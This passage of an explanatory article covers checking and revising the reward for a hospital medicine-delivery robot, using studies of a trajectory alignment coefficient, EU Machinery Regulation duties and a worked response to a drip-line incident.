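Their example is a car with the same scores as the medicine robot: 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so it averages 9 − 5 = 4. The reward ranks this option above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

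A crash penalty of 100,000 would raise the coefficient to 1, but so would a penalty of 91, under which one crash for about every nine successful trips would still be acceptable. A coefficient of 1 applies only to the runs that people ranked. To check for a risk of one in 10,000, the hospital would have to ask people about risks of roughly that size, which are hard to judge from video clips.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two ready-made rewards for the hunger-and-thirst game. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. The paper reports a relative improvement of 41%, which is nearly 30 percentage points in absolute terms.

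This was a favourable test. The "expert" ranking behind the coefficient came from the game's own measure of success, which the researchers also used to judge the trained agents. A real pharmacy manager's ranking would be less reliable. The participants didn't have to write a reward, and the researchers didn't count the time needed to rank the runs.

In a more realistic follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each of a set of paired clips. All the participants could see how their weights scored the clips, but only six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the other five.

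The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. In a group of five, an average of 20% with an error of 20 points suggests that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's rewards hardly ever did. One more reward that worked as well would have doubled the group's average. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value.

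Studies this small can show that a tool is worth trying, but not how much it helps or whether it would help in a hospital. They give better evidence that a problem exists. With 30 participants, the true share of people who would fail Booth and colleagues' task could be between about 35% and 71%, and even 35% is worrying for such a simple game.

Participants who saw the coefficient still had to tune their weights, changing them 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, though they found the task less demanding. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a version that lets a program learn the reward directly from people's choices. In tests on three simulated tasks, it did at least as well as the usual method. A hospital should still put a learned reward through the same checks, because that reward also depends on which runs people compared.

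### Intended use and foreseeable misuse

All these checks start from a formula, but machinery law also requires a statement in ordinary words. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Its definition of machinery is broad enough to include a motorised delivery robot.

Manufacturers must carry out a risk assessment, which includes determining the machine's limits. Those limits cover its *intended use*, as described in the instructions, and its *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is unintended use that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour".

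The medicine robot's intended use might be to carry up to 20 kilograms of medicines in locked drawers from the pharmacy to Wards 1 to 6, along level indoor corridors, with trained staff opening the drawers. Foreseeable misuse might include a patient using the robot as a walking frame, a child climbing onto it, or a porter dragging it out of the way in an emergency.

Writing down the misuse helps to correct a purpose that is too narrow. "Deliver medicines before the dose is due" leaves out patients who lean on the robot, but the manufacturer has to design for them. Under the regulation, the manufacturer must first try to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by making the robot too stable to tip or roll away, then add protective measures against any remaining risk, and only then rely on a warning label.

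The statement of intended use helps prevent vague purposes. Under the regulation, the control system of an autonomous machine must not cause actions beyond "its defined task and movement space". A manufacturer could hardly show that a robot met this requirement if its task were "support the nurses", because nobody could say which actions went beyond that task.

The regulation doesn't cover everything a hospital cares about. It protects health and safety and, where relevant, property, animals and the environment, so a robot that reads prescriptions aloud could comply. The risk assessment must cover interactions between machines arranged to work as a single whole, but the medicine robot and another company's cleaning robot are not. The hospital should therefore tell the manufacturer about the wet floors.

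The rules for AI in machines are still changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Article 3 of the Omnibus requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. According to a briefing on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, these requirements must reflect duties in the EU's AI Act, including monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

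The Commission has until August 2028 to do this, as Ståhl and Romani (2026) point out in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

Technical standards provide some of the detail. Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* links the regulation's opening requirements to EN ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. Standards bodies revise these documents, so a hospital should ask the manufacturer which standards and editions it followed.

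### Revising the purpose after an incident

Suppose that after three months of use, the robot backs away from the nurses' desk on Ward 4 and pulls out a patient's drip line that was trailing across the floor. The obvious fix, a rule against driving over drip lines, would not cover an oxygen tube, a catheter bag or a blanket hanging from a wheelchair. It might not even prevent a repeat, as Waymo found with school buses. The hospital could take these steps instead.

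1. **Restrict the robot and save the records.** The robot stops serving Ward 4 until a set date, so that the temporary restriction doesn't become permanent by default. The hospital copies the logs before a software update can overwrite them. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to make it possible to record an autonomous machine's safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that they can prove compliance to the authorities. A hospital that wants the data for its own investigations should put this in the purchase contract.

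2. **Find out whether the purpose was at fault.** Engineers score the actual run and a version changed just enough to prevent the harm. Suppose the robot backed out immediately and scored 910, and waiting 20 seconds for a nurse to move the line would have scored 890. The reward favoured the harmful run, so it needs to change. If the safer run had scored higher, the engineers should look first at the sensors, the training or the brakes, because a new rule might fix none of them.

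3. **Describe the outcome to avoid.** "Do not pull, trap or disconnect anything attached to a patient" covers the drip line and the oxygen tube. "Do not disturb patients" would again be too vague. If the robot can't detect thin tubes, the engineers also need a rule it can follow, such as not reversing near a patient until a nurse confirms that the way is clear.

4. **Test the new wording on cases its author hasn't seen.** Nurses, patients and cleaners describe 20 situations, including some harmful runs and some ordinary ones that the robot should complete. The engineer sees ten while writing the rule and the other ten afterwards. A rule that works only on the first ten fits the incident too closely. People from the ward should supply the cases, because an engineer who overlooked drip lines may well overlook catheter bags too.

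5. **Repeat the earlier checks.** A new penalty can upset the balance between the existing ones, so engineers recalculate the acceptable risk and compare the reward's ranking with people's again. They also replay past incidents and a sample of normal deliveries, in case the robot now refuses to leave a bedside.

6. **Update the written statement and return the robot gradually.** Trailing lines go into the description of the conditions in which the robot works. The hospital also asks the manufacturer whether the change is a "substantial modification". Under the Machinery Regulation, this can be a purely digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, if it adds a hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Raising the robot's speed to make up for the extra waiting might qualify. The robot then makes its first trips back to Ward 4 with a member of staff walking beside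 it, ready to press the stop button.
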